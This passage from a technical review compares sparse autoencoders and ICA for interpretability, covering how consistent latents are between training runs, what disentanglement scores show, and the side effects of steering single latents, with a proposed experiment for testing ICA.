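Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs. They measure this with the cosine-based MCC, using the directions from a second run in place of the true ones. TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M averaged about 0.80, with scores ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common ones. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar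 directions averaged 8.3, and those with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

The two papers have conflicting results on which SAEs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent. Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each type most consistent, which may explain part of the difference. They also offer a proof that two TopK SAEs must agree under ideal conditions, but it requires 940,800 suitable examples even for an SAE with 16 latents, three of them active. Their synthetic test with an SAE of that size used 50,000.

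Latents can be right even when consistency is low. In another of their synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true factors matched the true directions with a score of 0.95 but one another with only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed several good solutions. High consistency also doesn't prove that the latents are right, because absorption and hedging result from the training objective and separate runs can be expected to repeat them.

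Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a reason not to worry too much about unstable latents. Stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually. Groups of unstable latents also tended to span the same low-dimensional spaces in every run, even though the SAEs represented those spaces with different directions.

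The amount of training data has a large effect on consistency that benchmark scores mostly miss. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
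| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Over the same range, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and most of the other SAEBench scores did not improve steadily with more data. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens could therefore score almost as well as the reference while sharing hardly any latents with it.

The percentages may even overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights.

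Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that, within a single SAE, rare latents often switched off when the text was paraphrased. This happened more often in TopK SAEs that allowed more active latents.

### Does ICA need the same test?

ICA has no sparsity weight to tune, and if Comon's conditions hold, runs with enough data should find the same components. But FastICA starts from random directions and can stop at different local optima. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) also attributes differences between runs to noise and too few observations.

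Gaussian factors also cause instability. As with Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces, each run can return different perpendicular axes in the plane that two such factors span. The best matches between two runs still have an average cosine similarity of about 0.90, because each axis from one run is always within 45 degrees of an axis from the other. Meaningless directions can produce a high average, so it is safer to check each component separately.

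Li and colleagues tested how reproducible ICA's components are for word embeddings, using a method called Icasso. They ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words and grouped all the resulting components into 300 clusters by the correlation between their scores on the words. A cluster's quality is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside the cluster, so a component that recurs almost exactly in every run gives a quality close to 1. Only 118 of the 300 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese had a quality above 0.8, so most of ICA's components were not reproducible despite its simpler objective. When they tried BERT, an early language model, ICA did not converge, which they attribute mainly to a lack of data.

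ICA fits may be more stable when they have fewer components. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average stability across eight ICA fits with different starting points, but each fit had only 32 components.

There appear to be no comparable figures for the activations inside current language models. Liu and Han's convergence results are for single runs, and a component that converges in one run may not reappear in the next.

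A proper test would give each run a different sample of activations as well as a different starting point. A direction that points at one unusual activation could recur in every run on the same sample, but it would disappear when the sample changed. The test would also need little computation, since by the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B, ten ICA fits to a layer take about 1/200 of the computation needed to train one SAE with 16,384 latents.

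## Does a high disentanglement score mean concepts can be changed separately?

MCC and DCI measure how closely a decomposition's coordinates track known concepts. People who want to edit a model need something stronger. If a latent tracks only sentiment, they would like to change that latent and alter the sentiment of the text without altering its tense or topic. This inference has three premises:

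1. On ordinary text, the latent's activation tracks sentiment and no other concept.
2. The direction that the latent adds to the activation affects what later layers read as sentiment, and nothing else that they read.
3. Later layers process sentiment separately, so a change in it doesn't spread to other concepts.

A disentanglement score is evidence for the first premise only.

### Where the inference can fail

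An SAE latent's encoder weights determine its value, and its decoder direction determines how changing that value affects the activation. Disentanglement scores depend only on the latent's values. Suppose a latent in the two-neuron layer has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6) and decoder direction (1, 0). It tracks sentiment perfectly, but raising it by 1 adds (1, 0) to the activation, which changes sentiment by 0.8 and tense by −0.6. Training for reconstruction discourages a mismatch this large, but smaller ones can remain.

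If directions overlap, changing one factor also changes the readings of others, even when every direction is correct. In the pentagon, for example, raising one factor changes the readings of the other four. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the output for a simplified linear model. The part of the bound due to the edit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the squared overlaps between directions.

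The third premise fails if the model computes one concept from another, as may happen with a city's country and language in RAVEL.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a more general point. If natural text never moves the activation along some direction, two networks could give identical outputs on all natural text but respond differently to an edit along that direction. Correlations, probe weights and class averages depend only on natural text, so they cannot distinguish the two networks.

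Researchers can get the missing information from the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to a small edit. On four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues removed single latents and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss, probably because it read only the last token and so often predicted no change. The team also compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so nearly every edit moved activations outside the range observed in that group. Larger samples would cover more directions.

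### Four concepts in generated sentences

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested the whole inference. Their grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a label for four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

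For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" has the values passive, past, neutral and news. The team varied the correlation between the values positive and science from 0 to 1 in the SAEs' training text by adding positive sentences about science. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences.

The team used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B without changing either model. They trained four kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, SpADE (which measures an activation's distance from learned points) and the sparse shift autoencoder (which learns from differences between texts). They compared these with public SAEs trained on general text, an SAE with random weights, raw neurons and supervised linear probes.

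Probes had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined, and fell sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders did best among the unsupervised methods. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, but were much better at finding the past tense.

Sparse shift autoencoders kept a steady MCC even when the correlation between concepts was 1. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, which is puzzling because the theory requires that concepts don't always change together. They themselves note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

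The DCI scores suggested why MCC was imperfect. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was low. Most latents seemed to track one concept, while each concept was spread over several latents. Adding latents to a probe generally helped little after about the first ten, though the number was higher for ReLU SAEs.

The high disentanglement scores should be interpreted with some caution because the team measured importance with decision trees, which gave raw pixels a high score in Eastwood and colleagues' experiment. The score can also rise simply because there are many coordinates. Raw neurons scored lower than the SAEs, but there are far fewer of them. The ReLU SAEs were also barely sparse, with 40–50% of their latents active at a time.

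Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering one latent might fail to change its own concept, because other latents also carry that concept. They did not expect the steering to change other concepts much.

### Steering one latent at a time

For each concept value, such as past tense, the team took the latent whose activation correlated most with it. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that only the edit could change the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

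Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the team steers the latent for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums cover only the values of other concepts. Selectivity is high if the latent for past tense changes past tense much more than it changes sentiment, voice or domain. Independence is high if the latents for those other concepts have little effect on past tense.

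The sums leave out the intended effect, so the scores have no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means the side effects together equal the intended effect. If a sentiment latent changed everything equally, its selectivity would be 1/8, because the other three concepts have eight values in total.

The table gives the mean scores, with the highest score for any single latent or concept value in brackets.

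| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
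| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally raised the intended concept, but in every row of the table the mean side effects added up to more than the intended effect. For a sentiment latent with a selectivity of 0.25, the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the best mean, the average side effect is about 15% as large, which might be acceptable for some uses.

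Mueller and colleagues take the maxima as a sign that each kind of SAE captures at least one concept selectively. That seems generous for the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, where the best latents' side effects added up to two or three times the intended effect. Correlation in the training text had no consistent influence. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.9 made TopK latents less selective on Pythia and more selective on Gemma.

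The table covers only SAEs. Without the same scores for a supervised direction, it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the SAEs and how much from the way the models process these concepts.

### Additive effects can still be mixed

The team also steered two latents at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. They predicted the joint effect by adding the effects of steering each latent alone, then compared the prediction with the actual change. The predictions were almost perfect, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. Mueller and colleagues call latents disjoint when their effects add in this way.

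It is tempting to conclude that disjoint latents control separate things, but the two-neuron layer shows why that doesn't follow:

| Edit | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
|---|---|---|
| Raise neuron 1 by 1 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Raise neuron 2 by 1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Raise both by 1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the neurons pass the additivity test even though each one changes both concepts. Any two edits pass this test if the measurement depends linearly on the edit.

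This result was close to guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders. They were trained on the final layer, where the probes are also applied, so each edit goes more or less directly into a linear probe. The result is more informative for the ReLU and TopK SAEs, which are in the middle layer. There, it shows that the later layers respond almost linearly to these edits, and that the side effects come from each edit alone rather than from interactions between edits.

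Even when the effects of edits add up in a probe's readings, they may not add up in the generated text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined steering directions for several writing traits and scored the model's answers. Each added trait weakened the expression of the traits overall, and with four traits, most methods produced no expression of them or even the opposite. The steering directions were not SAE latents, and some of the combined edits also made the text incoherent.

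### Latents that detect and latents that control

One explanation for the gap between tracking and steering is that different latents do the two jobs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then computed two scores:

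- The **input score** is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The **output score** is the rise in the probability of the best-ranked of those tokens, adjusted for its rank, when the latent is amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents scored high on both. A layer-8 latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

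Choosing latents by output score improved steering. On AxBench's concepts, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 had an average steering score of 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 0.47 in another. Without the filter, Arad and colleagues' own runs scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering improved the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the threshold.

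Other work finds the same separation without SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the raw activation dimensions that best detect a concept are almost entirely different from those that best produce it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares the direction used to read a mathematical concept with the direction that most strongly makes the model write its name. The median cosine between the two directions was 0.02 or less in two models, close to what unrelated directions would give.

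This distinction explains why a correlational score is weak evidence about steering, but it only partly explains Mueller and colleagues' results. A latent that detects a concept without controlling it should have little effect on that concept, yet their latents changed both the intended concept and others. When the researchers instead chose latents by their estimated effect on the final probe, the effects grew much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing latents that control a concept therefore doesn't ensure that they control only that concept. The output score has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure side effects.

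### Do the side effects appear in real text?

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their study has only four concepts and that its sentences are much simpler than ordinary text. These simplifications make the labels exact and let every concept vary freely, but the results don't show how often SAE latents cause side effects in practice.

Relying on probes is a more serious concern, because a probe is trained on natural activations, and setting a latent to five times its maximum produces activations unlike any of them. The probe might register a change in tense that does not appear in the text. Gangloff found a mismatch of this kind when steering with a mathematical concept's direction. The steered text raised the model's internal reading of the concept by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model judge comparing the texts detected no difference. Inserting a single sentence about the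 concept raised the reading by only 0.15, and the judge detected that change.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test that avoids this problem because the text itself is rated. The researchers steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or taking initiative, and a separate model rated every answer on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

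Some of these side effects are unavoidable because the behaviours are related in meaning. For example, an answer can hardly become more concise and more detailed at once. A single pattern, roughly long answers versus short ones, explained 64% of the variation in effects. But removing this pattern left about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged.

The effect between two concepts also often depended on which one was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in both orders, so it cannot predict these differences. It explained at most 23% of the variation overall. Making directions perpendicular may therefore help less than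 Miller and colleagues' bound suggests.

Ong and colleagues found that side effects on several concepts are common in generated text. They steered with differences between class averages rather than SAE latents, so these side effects aren't limited to SAEs or probes, but the study doesn't show that SAEs have them at the same rate.

There is less evidence on SAEs themselves. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 latents in each of four models, including Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and counted how many latents in a later layer moved. Simple statistics, such as how crowded the directions around a latent are, partly predicted this count, but the best predictor differed between models, and prediction was weakest on Gemma. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared an SAE with an otherwise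 identical autoencoder whose penalty doesn't produce sparsity. Steering with the second autoencoder moved activations up to 4.9 times as much relative to classes it wasn't meant to affect. Sparsity therefore seems to reduce side effects, though it doesn't remove them.

### An experiment that would include ICA

Mueller and colleagues did not test ICA, and Liu and Han left steering with ICA components for future work. The test would be interesting because, when a layer has as many components as dimensions, changing one component's score and mapping back through the inverse matrix leaves every other score unchanged.

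Suppose again that sentiment lies along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8), and that ICA has found both. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the sentiment score by 1 and leaves the tense score unchanged. Adding the vector that reads sentiment, (1, −0.75), by mistake would change sentiment by 1.56 and tense by −0.94. Using the inverse of the matrix that reads the scores therefore makes it possible to change one score without changing the others within the layer. However, the components may not match the concepts, and later layers may not keep them separate.

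A fair comparison could reuse the four-concept sentences:

1. Fit ICA to general text at the layers used for the SAEs, and repeat the fit with new samples and starting points. Include PCA and a random rotation as controls of the same size, and differences between class averages as a supervised reference.
2. Choose a coordinate for each concept value on one half of the sentences, once by correlation and once by its effect on the output. Treat the two sides of each ICA component separately.
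3. Edit the score within its natural range, then restore the original length of the activation, which Liu and Han's method divides out. If the layer has fewer components than dimensions, also keep the part of the activation that they miss.
4. Adjust the edits so that every method changes the intended concept by the same amount, and compare the side effects on the other three, using both probes and blind ratings of generated text.

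The third step avoids the extreme activations of the original study. The fourth step is needed because one ICA component may carry more of a concept than one SAE latent. Without matching, a difference in side effects could reflect a difference in strength.

If ICA had fewer side effects than PCA and the random rotation, that would be evidence that non-Gaussian directions are closer to the ones the model uses. If even the supervised directions changed several concepts, the model's later layers would be the more likely cause, and a better decomposition of the same layer might not help.
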